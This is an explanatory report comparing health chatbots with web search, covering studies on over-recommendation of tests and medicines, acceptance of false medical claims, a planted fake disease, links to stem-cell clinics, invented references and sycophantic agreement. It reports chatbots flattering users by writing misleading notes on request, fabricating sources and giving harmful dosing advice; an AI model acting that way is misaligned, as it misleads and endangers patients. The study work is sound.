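A chatbot can remain overly cautious after suggesting a diagnosis. Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, tested ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot from Baidu. In 384 consultations, two trained people followed fixed scripts to play patients with asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of heart pain.

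ERNIE Bot reached the right diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations and suggested a correct medicine in 94.3%. But it recommended at least one unnecessary test in 91.9% and at least one unnecessary or inappropriate medicine in 57.8%. It suggested an average of four medicines per consultation. Patients who described themselves as wealthier got longer lists of tests and medicines for the same symptoms.

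These consultations used a model that is now very old and took place between December 2023 and April 2024. In February 2025, Si and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with 40 consultations each for local primary care doctors and two newer chatbots.

| | Correct diagnosis | Any unnecessary test | Any inappropriate medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 25.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 92.5% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
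| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

Some of the gap arises because the chatbots suggested more tests and medicines overall. ChatGPT-4o recommended an average of 5.5 medicines, compared with 0.65 for the doctors, and a longer list is more likely to include a mistake. Similar proportions of the chatbots' and doctors' tests and medicines were unnecessary. The doctors also missed most of the diagnoses, so their shorter lists don't mean they gave better care.

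A chatbot can't order a scan or write a prescription, which limits the direct harm. But a patient may take its recommendations to a doctor who finds it easier to agree than to argue, or buy a recommended medicine over the counter. Si and colleagues did not study what patients do with the advice, and their study covered only two illnesses, too few to show how often chatbots recommend unnecessary treatment in general.

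### What users say they did

In KFF's poll of February and March 2026, 16% of US adults said they had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care. PBS carried a report about an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether a problem is worth taking time off for.

In the West Health and Gallup survey, 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of AI. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate that this represents 14 million adults, but that total is too high to fit their other figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that about 66 million people have ever used AI for health. Recent users can't outnumber that group, so 14% of them should be no more than about 9 million.

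The same survey found possible benefits, though it relied on users' own judgments, which nobody checked. Among people who had used AI for health, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

Some people in Britain also use chatbots in place of professional care. King's College London reports that 15% of 2,093 UK adults surveyed in March 2026 had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another health service. King's Health Partners (2026) reports that 21% of those who had asked AI for health advice had decided against professional care because of it. Seeing a GP is free in Britain, so cost alone can't explain why people use a chatbot instead.

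*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in Saudi Arabia in which 22.3% of participants said they had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, and 25.3% said they had sought care because AI recommended it. A survey with questions only about skipped visits would miss the second group.

### Income, insurance and age

Many low-income Americans who ask AI about their health do so partly because of the cost of care. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of at least $180,000. In KFF's poll, 32% of users with incomes below $40,000 said the cost of care was a major reason they used AI.

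Insurance is less consistently linked to using AI for health. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports from KFF's data that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health, compared with 31% of insured adults. Most of that gap seems to come from mental health, for which 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults had used AI. KFF found no difference between the two groups in use for physical health.

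Age makes a clearer difference to whether people follow up with a doctor. In KFF's poll, 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice, and 21% had used it and not followed up, which is more than half of the users in that age group. But many of them may have asked about something that didn't need a doctor, and young adults are generally healthier.

These breakdowns by income and insurance show who uses AI and why, but not who skips visits because of it. Someone who couldn't afford an appointment might have stayed at home even without a chatbot. The fair comparison for that person is between a chatbot and no advice, and even an imperfect chatbot could help by recognising a stroke.

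### From reported visits to measured ones

None of these surveys shows whether a skipped visit did any harm, and they can't include anyone who died after waiting too long. PBS reports that about eight in ten adults still consult health professionals, and treats this as a sign that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking care. The figure shows that chatbots haven't replaced doctors, but the same people could still be making fewer or later visits.

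Company records don't depend on people's memory, but they often stop before the visit. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared records from a symptom questionnaire with those from a conversational version that used the same reasoning engine. All four authors are from Infermedica, which makes triage tools. The study looked at the care people intended to seek, but in the Portuguese study of Ada, many people's plans differed from the care they got. Intentions are therefore a poor substitute for records of visits.

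That Portuguese study comes closest to measuring what happened, but Ada is a symptom checker rather than a general chatbot. None of the tests and surveys described here links general chatbot use to a measured delay in care or to a patient's later health.

### Why chatbots may differ from search

In Levine and Mehrotra's study, searching barely changed people's accuracy in judging how urgently care was needed. One likely reason is that search results rarely gave a direct instruction. People could find support both for going to hospital and for staying at home, and they drew different conclusions.

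A chatbot that gives direct advice could push many users in the same direction, either toward care or away from it. In the Netherlands and Britain, websites with clear advice on when to seek care appear to have reduced GP consultations. But most of the chatbots in these tests tend to recommend more care than people need, so if people followed their advice, they would probably make more unnecessary visits.

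So far, though, people often don't follow it. Most participants in the German trial kept their first decision after reading ChatGPT's reply.

Chatbots can over-triage in tests while many users report skipping visits, perhaps because users choose which part of a reply to act on. Some of the reassurance they received will also have been correct. A person who can't afford a doctor has a reason to accept reassurance and ignore a recommendation to go, while an anxious person with good insurance may do the opposite. A cautious chatbot could therefore add unnecessary visits among people with easy access to care and do little to prevent late ones among people without it.

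## Do chatbots repeat false health claims, and are they believed more than search results?

People also ask chatbots whether a treatment works, whether a vaccine is safe or what they should eat. A chatbot usually gives one answer, while a page of search results offers several. The number of people a chatbot misleads depends on how often its answers are false and how readily people believe them.

### The same questions put to search engines and language models

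*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) compared search engines with language models on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. The questions came from a research competition on health misinformation, whose organisers based the correct answers on medical consensus. The team collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo. Software picked out relevant passages from each page, and a language model judged whether they said yes, no or neither. The team also put the same questions to seven language models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

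The language models were right about 80% of the time, which is about as good as the search results that gave a clear yes or no, 80% to 90% of which were right. The figure for search results falls to 50% to 70% if pages without a clear answer are counted as failures.

Real searchers skip pages that don't answer their question, so the researchers simulated two kinds of user. The "lazy" user accepted the first yes-or-no answer, which took about two results to find. The "diligent" user read until three pages had given an answer, which took about five results, and accepted the majority answer. The lazy user did as well as the diligent one or better, and both did worse than the language models.

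Checking three pages didn't help. If 85% of pages with an answer were right and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of three would be right 94% of the time. The lack of improvement suggests that pages about the same question tend to share the same mistake, as the Chinese search results did for questions whose true answer was no.

Language models' accuracy varied widely around the 80% figure. On the newest set of questions, ChatGPT scored 76% when it received the question alone and 90% when the prompt steered it towards expert sources. Few members of the public would think to write such a prompt. GPT-4 did well on that set but scored only 68% on an older one, even with the expert prompt. Most of the mistakes shared by all the models contradicted medical consensus, such as GPT-4's answer that evening primrose oil may help with eczema. Other answers were marked wrong but were harmless.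 When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, the models' answer was that nobody should swallow it, but the official answer was yes, because bleach disinfects surfaces.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions and answers may have been in some models' training data, which would inflate their scores. Ren and Sun (2026) found a similar advantage for language models in a smaller study, *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*. Experts rated answers collected in December 2024 from five language models and three search engines, and the median quality score was 4.00 for the models and 3.50 for the search engines. However, orthodontics attracts fewer false claims than cancer or vaccines.

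Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the Spanish team also gave some of the models passages from Google's top results. This raised the weakest model's accuracy on one set of questions from 36% to more than 70%, but four of the five models did worse on the COVID-19 questions. The models hardly ever failed when they received three correct passages, but when all three were wrong, their accuracy fell sharply on two of the three question sets. Part of that fall may reflect the difficulty of the questions, since a question on which Google returns three wrong passages is probably hard. Still, a chatbot that searches is likely to repeat some of the errors in the search results.

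### AI summaries in China

AI summaries are a useful middle case between search links and chatbots because they give a single answer, as a chatbot does, but without a conversation. Liu and colleagues tested the AI summaries and links on Baidu, Bing and Sogou between January and March 2026, along with three Chinese language models without web search. More than half of the questions were about health.

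| | Right when it gave a definite answer | Gave no definite answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines (first definite result) | 74.1% to 75.2% | 4.5% to 16.8% | 61.6% to 71.8% |
| AI summaries | 73.8% to 74.3% | 17.5% to 24.1% | 56.3% to 61.3% |
| Language models without search | 73.2% to 78.9% | 24.4% to 57.3% | 33.7% to 55.3% |

The last column counts "uncertain" as wrong, which is harsh because a person who learns that the evidence is unclear may ask a pharmacist instead of buying the product, as they might after reading a false "yes". If we count only definite answers, the summaries were almost exactly as accurate as the links below them.

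They differed in the kind of mistake they made. When the true answer was no, the first search result to give a definite answer was usually wrong. The language models and AI summaries also did worse on these questions, but not nearly as badly, with the models scoring just under 65% at best and the summaries just under 60%. When the true answer was yes, the summaries were slightly less accurate than the first definite search result. So a person asking about a useless remedy would probably have done better with the summary than with that result, and a person asking about an effective one slightly worse.

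These scores call for more caution than those in the Spanish study. Liu and colleagues took the right answers from web passages that people had judged to answer the question, which doesn't guarantee that the passages were true. They also used DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they tested, to write the answer key. This doesn't seem to have helped its score much, since it was the least accurate of the nine systems when it gave a definite answer. The results may also not apply to Google's summaries in other languages.

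### Questions meant to trip a chatbot

Yes-or-no questions leave out the advice that a chatbot volunteers. For *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the replies, calling a reply problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

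By that standard, 49.6% of the replies were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic replies, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. Tests that use only yes-or-no questions may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are.

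BMJ Group also states that 58% of Grok's replies were highly problematic. That can't be right, because the study reports a much smaller departure from the average. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) gives 58% as the share of Grok's replies with any problem, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Overall, the five chatbots did not clearly differ in quality.

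Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* quotes one of them, about how much raw milk a person should drink for its health benefits. A good reply has to reject the assumption that raw milk is healthy. Some people do ask such questions, but the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often chatbots answer ordinary health questions badly, and the researchers accept that their approach may overstate the problem. They also didn't compare the chatbots with search engines, which might have done just as badly on raw milk.

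Rates have been lower for questions closer to those patients ask. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites Draelos and colleagues' test of four chatbots, including GPT-4o. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama) of replies were problematic, and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

Newer models look better again, though the tests are small and cover narrow subjects. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of questions about a wrist injury, 8 of 44 replies contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none contained potentially harmful advice. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, but each gave only 11 replies, so their true error rates could still be as high as about one in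 four. A torn wrist ligament is also a much less contested subject than stem cells or diets. Nobody appears to have repeated Tiller's questions with current models, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to better models rather than easier questions.

### False claims in a doctor's letter

A false claim can also come from the user, who may paste in a hospital letter or a forum post. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes an experiment that Omar, Klang and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026. They asked models to judge whether texts contained false information. The texts were real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk.

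Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that 20 models were tested, though Mount Sinai's own account mentions only nine. The models accepted 32% of the false claims when these were presented without persuasive framing. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted 10.6% overall, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, accepted over 60%. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that some models with medical training did worse than general ones. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

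The models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in hospital notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Klang concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the claims differed as well as the style. A model will have seen common myths like those on Reddit corrected on many websites, but it won't have seen corrections of a recommendation that a researcher recently invented for a hospital note.

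A cleaner test of style kept the claim the same and changed the sentence around it. Saying that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 points. Saying that a senior doctor endorsed it raised acceptance from 32% to 35%. Science-Based Medicine calls this increase dramatic in one place and, more accurately, very slight in another.

The 8.9% figure is more relevant to ordinary users, since most people's messages to a chatbot read more like Reddit posts than hospital documents. However, the models were instructed to look for false information, which a person asking about her discharge letter would probably not do. They also had to accept or reject each claim, with no option to flag it as unusual and worth checking with the hospital.

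### A disease that does not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease to test whether chatbots would pick up false claims from the web. They called it bixonimania and described it as a discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that blue light caused it.

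Some of these replies came after someone had asked about bixonimania by name. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time on screens. Few people with sore eyes would have continued the conversation that far.

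She thinks chatbots picked up the claim from the web text that companies use to train models. But Cha reports that chatbots were citing the disease within weeks, which is very quick for a new round of training. Some probably found the papers by searching the web.

If so, an ordinary search engine could have led people to the same papers. But the papers were full of warnings. One stated that "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A person who opened the link might have noticed these warnings, which someone reading the chatbot's summary had no chance to see. Search has this advantage only if people read what they open, and some scientists evidently didn't, because a peer-reviewed journal article later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made chatbots more likely to present the disease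 as real.

Inventing a new disease is the easiest way to get a chatbot to repeat a false claim, because no other page contradicts it. The experiment shows that a chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood, but it can't show how often people receive one.

### Links to private clinics

Companies have a stronger motive than researchers to influence what chatbots say. Wei Zexi found his useless cancer treatment through a search engine advertisement, and a November 2026 study suggests that chatbots can send people to similar sellers without any advertisement. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They also asked about autism and cerebral palsy, and ran the questions from five cities. Many clinics sell stem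 cell treatments for these conditions without good evidence that they work.

The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, about nine per reply. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of them, and businesses selling treatments for 23.4%. Government and other public bodies accounted for only 3.7%.

| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
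| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The gap between 53% and 0.8% suggests that the problem is fixable and depends heavily on how a company chooses sources. The university's account doesn't say which chatbot versions the researchers used, so the ranking may already be out of date.

About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, although none of the questions mentioned it. Snyder and colleagues believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in more searches, which would mean that pages written to attract search traffic also get links from chatbots.

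The figures are counts of sources, so they don't show how many replies said that stem cells work, and a reply could link to a clinic to warn people about it. The number of commercial links is also a poor guide to accuracy. Grok had almost none, yet an earlier version of it produced more highly problematic replies than expected in Tiller's audit. The study had no search-engine group, so it can't show whether someone who typed the same questions into Google would have seen fewer clinics.

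### Are inaccurate answers believed?

The best-known experiment on trust compared AI answers with doctors' answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar and colleagues (2024) used questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* reports that they took 150 questions and generated new answers with GPT-3, a model released before ChatGPT. Doctors then sorted the AI answers by accuracy. According to MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 laypeople evaluated the answers.

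Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the accurate AI answers highest for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them, even when the advice was potentially harmful or would have led them to see a doctor unnecessarily.

Participants couldn't tell the AI's answers from the doctors', so their ratings mostly reflect the text itself, not the greater trust in AI than in doctors that headlines reported. A long, tidy answer from GPT-3 may have read better than a busy doctor's short reply on a website. Participants preferred accurate AI answers to inaccurate ones, but they didn't notice that a well-written wrong answer was worse than a doctor's.

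Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write far better, so their mistakes may be more convincing. The experiment doesn't show which change matters more.

It also provides little evidence about search, because none of its participants saw a results page. In research on preferences, people have tended to favour search over chatbots. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada describe a study by Caramancion in which people preferred language models for tasks that needed detailed understanding, but search engines for medical information. Such preferences can change quickly as people get used to a tool. They also don't measure belief, since someone can prefer Google and still believe whatever ChatGPT tells them.

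Chatbot users are divided over whether to trust AI. Tim Lash, president of the West Health Policy Center, told Cha about its survey with Gallup, in which one third of people trusted the AI they used, as many used it despite distrusting it, and the remainder had no firm view. In the German trial, most people kept their first decision after reading ChatGPT's advice.

That trial asked people to judge symptoms, which most people already have some opinion about. They probably defer more on whether an unfamiliar treatment works. The experiments with wrong extracts and wrong AI summaries showed that a single prominent answer can persuade people without any conversation, and that a search engine can supply one too. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot is even more persuasive. To do that, researchers would have to give the same false claim to some people in a chatbot's reply, to others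 in an AI summary and to others in a list of links.

### Confident wording, references and disclaimers

In Tiller's audit, the chatbots answered confidently, and few replies included a caveat or disclaimer. Meta AI refused two of the 250 questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternatives to chemotherapy, and the other chatbots refused none. Tiller told Cha that an authoritative tone gives an answer "false credibility". This is plausible, but the audit didn't test readers, so it can't show how much tone adds to an answer's credibility.

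Confidence is most misleading when a chatbot has few facts about the case. Cha describes a Mass General Brigham study that gave 29 medical cases to 21 models in 2025. The models did well once they had nearly all the facts. When they had only a few early details, such as that the patient was a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain, they settled on conclusions too soon and got about 80% of their answers wrong. Search results for "abdominal pain" list too many causes for the reader to choose among, but they don't give the impression that anyone has worked out the answer.

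None of the five chatbots in Tiller's audit gave a fully accurate list of sources. Some of the sources were fabricated, meaning that the chatbot made them up instead of repeating something it found. Newer models still invented references in the rosacea study, with the share ranging from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids false sources but leaves readers with nothing to check.

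A reader who tries to open an invented source will discover the problem immediately. A link to a stem cell clinic is more deceptive because it works, and the page may look like medical research. Snyder says chatbots present their information "as a sort of ground truth with a little link" that seems reputable. Readers can't discover either problem without opening the link, and references could make an answer more credible to people who never do, though that too needs an experiment.

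Disclaimers seem an obvious remedy. Anthropic told Cha that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions, and OpenAI has worked with more than 250 doctors to make its models better at recognising uncertainty. These statements describe what the companies intend, and the audit found "few caveats" in chatbots as they were in February 2025, so neither shows how common disclaimers are now.

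A standard disclaimer would do little to make people doubt false answers more than true ones. If every reply ends with advice to consult a doctor, the advice doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and they learn to skip it. A warning is useful only if it appears more often when the chatbot is likely to be wrong. The Chinese results suggest that this is difficult. Qwen-Max declined to give a definite answer to 57.3% of the questions and was right on 78.9% of the rest, only about five points higher than models that declined far less often.

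### Fewer errors, harder to notice

Suppose 1,000 people look up whether a treatment works. A search engine leads 200 of them to a wrong answer and 800 to the right one, and half of each group believe what they read. So 100 people end up with a new false belief and 400 with a new true one. Now suppose a chatbot gives 150 people a wrong answer and 850 the right one, but 80% of each group believe it. Then 120 people end up with a new false belief and 680 with a new true one.

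The error rates in this example roughly match the better results above, but the rates of belief are invented because nobody has measured them side by side. The example shows that a more accurate source can still mislead more people if they trust it more. The chatbot would mislead fewer people than the search engine only if less than two thirds of people believed it. As it stands, the chatbot misleads 20 more people but also correctly informs many more, which would be a good exchange for most everyday questions but a bad one if those 20 people gave up chemotherapy.

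Greater accuracy may itself raise trust. Someone who has had 20 good answers from a chatbot has less reason to check the next one, and will be less prepared when one is wrong. The loss of checking is limited, though, because few searchers checked their sources in the first place.

Checking a chatbot's answer with a search engine may not help people catch an error. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada looked at what search engines returned for the questions that every language model got wrong. In the newest set of questions, 60% of the top ten results gave the right answer overall, but only 4% did for the questions every model got wrong. In the other two sets, the share fell from 53% to 6% and from 50% to 23%.

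There were only a handful of questions that every model got wrong, so the exact percentages mean little. But language models learn from the web, so it makes sense that a mistake widespread there would turn up in both chatbot answers and search results. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about evening primrose oil and looks it up on Google may well find the same claim and take it as confirmation.

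## Which harms could come from the conversation itself?

Unlike a web page, a chatbot can respond to a worried user's objections, fit its advice to him and, in many products, draw on what he told it months ago. These abilities help when the advice is good, but they could also cause harms that search didn't, or worsen existing ones. The evidence for these harms is weaker than the evidence on diagnosis and triage, and much of it consists of small surveys, forum posts, one published case report and allegations in lawsuits.

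### Reassurance at any hour

A woman who searches online for proof that the flutter in her chest is harmless will eventually have read most of what there is. Friends tire of the question, and a doctor may refuse to do a fourth ECG. A chatbot gives her a new reply every time, at any hour, and can address the exact detail that worries her. Clinicians think that in cyberchondria, reassurance brings brief relief and then renewed doubt. If they are right, a chatbot's unlimited replies could keep her asking.

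*Reassurance Robots* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people feel driven to repeat certain acts to relieve distressing thoughts. More than 25 posts described compulsions that involved AI. The posters sought reassurance from it, confessed things to it or had it make decisions for them. One kept asking about a possible pregnancy. Another wanted to stop because it was "just me seeking reassurance from a person who isn't even real".

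Many of these people described their own behaviour as a compulsion, which makes it less likely that the researchers mistook ordinary curiosity for one. But the posts can't show how common the problem is, because people who asked a chatbot once and felt better had little reason to post about it. They also can't show whether the people who did post would otherwise have spent the night searching Google.

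No study seems to have shown that chatbots cause cyberchondria. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* describes how they might do so, by giving fast, fluent replies that vary when someone repeats a question, but says direct evidence is lacking. *Alexithymia and Cyberchondria*, a review of research on cyberchondria in people who struggle to identify their emotions, found no studies that looked at chatbots directly.

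A Polish survey suggests that AI may calm some users. *Generative AI use before medical visits* recruited people through social media and found that those who trusted AI more were less likely to report that it had made them more anxious (correlation −.54). People may find an answer calming because they trust it, or they may stop trusting a tool that has frightened them. The survey measured trust and anxiety at the same time, with one question each, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't measure cyberchondria.

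Research on health searches suggests that the effect will differ between people. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues in which very health-anxious people felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with little health anxiety felt better. It also cites Wetzel and colleagues, who found that over half of the people using symptom checker apps scored above the clinical cutoff on a health anxiety questionnaire. Such a score isn't a diagnosis, but if chatbots attract similar users, the share who are vulnerable could be much larger than the 3.5% of Microsoft employees who called themselves hypochondriacs.

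*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* argues that excessive caution harms anxious people. The researchers asked Google's AI summaries and Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, about complications of a medical procedure, and judged that both replies could needlessly increase health anxiety. They assessed only the text and didn't test it on anxious patients. But chatbots often recommend a doctor to people who could stay at home, and an anxious user could take each recommendation as a new reason to worry.

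Repetition makes this worse even if most replies are sensible. Suppose that 5% of replies to a harmless symptom mention something frightening. A person who asks once probably won't get such a reply, but the chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repetition can also falsely reassure someone who is in real danger. If a chatbot gives the right warning four times out of five, someone who asks five times, hoping to hear that all is well, has a 67% chance of hearing it at least once. Replies within one conversation aren't independent, so the true figures would differ, but people who keep asking are more likely to get a rare bad answer.

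In principle, a chatbot could also help in a way that a results page can't, by noticing that a user has asked about the same symptom five times in a week, telling them so, and declining to go through the evidence again, as a therapist might. Chatbots have plausibly made an old harm worse, but nobody has demonstrated this yet. The studies needed to measure any relief they bring are also missing.

### Agreeing with a mistaken patient

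Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. A chatbot can therefore learn to agree with a user's false belief even when it has the facts to correct it.

In 2025 Shan Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham tested this with requests that made no medical sense. In one, the user claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, instead. The models could match such drug names correctly, but the GPT models wrote the misleading note every time, and even the most resistant model, a version of Llama, did so in 42% of cases. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the relevant facts, the best ones almost always refused.

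So the problem was not a lack of medical knowledge, and better instructions fixed much of it. But companies have since replaced the models tested, and writing a note on request isn't quite the same as endorsing a patient's theory about his headache.

Results for newer systems are mixed and less direct. When family or friends played down the symptoms in the ChatGPT Health test, the advice changed more often in borderline cases, but it rarely became unsafe. In the Mount Sinai experiment, models accepted false claims less often when the prompt said that many people believed them, so some kinds of social pressure don't work on chatbots. Neither experiment tested users who insisted on their own diagnosis over several messages, and good evidence on how current models handle that is hard to find.

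A November 2026 experiment looked at the person who hears the agreement. In *What's the Difference*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people eight short cases each. For each case, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with them, and answered again. Half of the recommendations were in a warm voice with breaths and "ums", and half were in a flat, mechanical one.

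People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% of those in which it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. The voice had no detectable effect on either result, although participants clearly noticed that the voices differed.

The paper calls this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The figures for changed diagnoses don't show that. Participants had no reason to switch when the advice agreed with them, and they switched almost half the time when it disagreed, which people who dismissed unwelcome advice would seldom do. The rise in confidence is better evidence of bias, though becoming more confident would be reasonable if the second opinion were independent.

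A little arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose a man has an even chance of being right about his diagnosis. An adviser who agrees with correct diagnoses 80% of the time and with wrong ones 20% of the time then agrees with him. The chance that he is right rises to 80%:

P(right given agreement) = (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80

Suppose instead that the adviser agrees with correct diagnoses 95% of the time and with wrong ones 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 54%, so he has learned almost nothing from the agreement. If he is as reassured as he would be by the first adviser, he is badly overconfident, and he can't tell from the reply which kind of adviser he has.

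Experts are vulnerable too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake.

In their own experiment, the researchers wrote the recommendations in advance, so no chatbot was involved. They are not medical professionals and didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell whether the people who switched did better or worse. Most participants came from the researchers' personal networks, and they were judging someone else's illness. Still, the 45.7% is striking next to the Levine and Mehrotra study, in which only about one in five people with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after searching. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but if a direct reply can change minds that easily, a chatbot that agrees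 with a wrong diagnosis misses a good chance to correct it.

The closest equivalent to sycophancy in search is a leading query, where the user's wording can bring up the half of the evidence they expect, as in the searches about coffee and blood pressure. *Cyberchondria in Older Adults and Its Relationship With Cognitive Fusion* likewise describes anxious people looking for information that fits their fears. But a search engine can only return existing pages, and a page about melanoma may also explain how to recognise a harmless growth. A chatbot can compose a new argument for whatever the user believes, using their own symptoms as evidence. Sycophancy probably makes an existing harm worse, though nobody has measured by how much.

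### Instructions for one patient

The best-known injury that doctors have linked to a chatbot's advice is a case of bromide poisoning. The patient's doctors described it in August 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. The 60-year-old man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. He came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and later had hallucinations. Bromide was once a common sedative, and doctors have long known that it causes such symptoms when it builds up in the body. The man recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

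The man was clearly poisoned, but what ChatGPT told him is much less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. He told them he had read there that bromide could replace chloride. They thought the reply had probably been about some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

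We therefore don't know whether ChatGPT recommended that he eat bromide, answered a vague chemistry question correctly, or gave a warning that he ignored. A search engine could also have led him to bromide, but a page about its use in hot tubs would have made that context clear, while a chatbot may state a fact without indicating where it applies. The chatbot might have prevented the episode by asking what he wanted the bromide for.

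Newer chatbots may well answer better, but one good reply would be weak evidence of that, because models can respond differently when someone repeats or rewords a question. A fair test would need many versions of the question, including some that never mention food.

A lawsuit filed in October 2026 describes far more personal instructions, and this time there is a record of the conversation. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. According to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report, 400 milligrams a day of the drug lamotrigine had reduced her seizures to a few a month. In November 2025 Amazon told her she would lose her job, and her permission to work in the US was due to end with it. She feared the drug was affecting her speech and would spoil her job interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT about cutting the dose.

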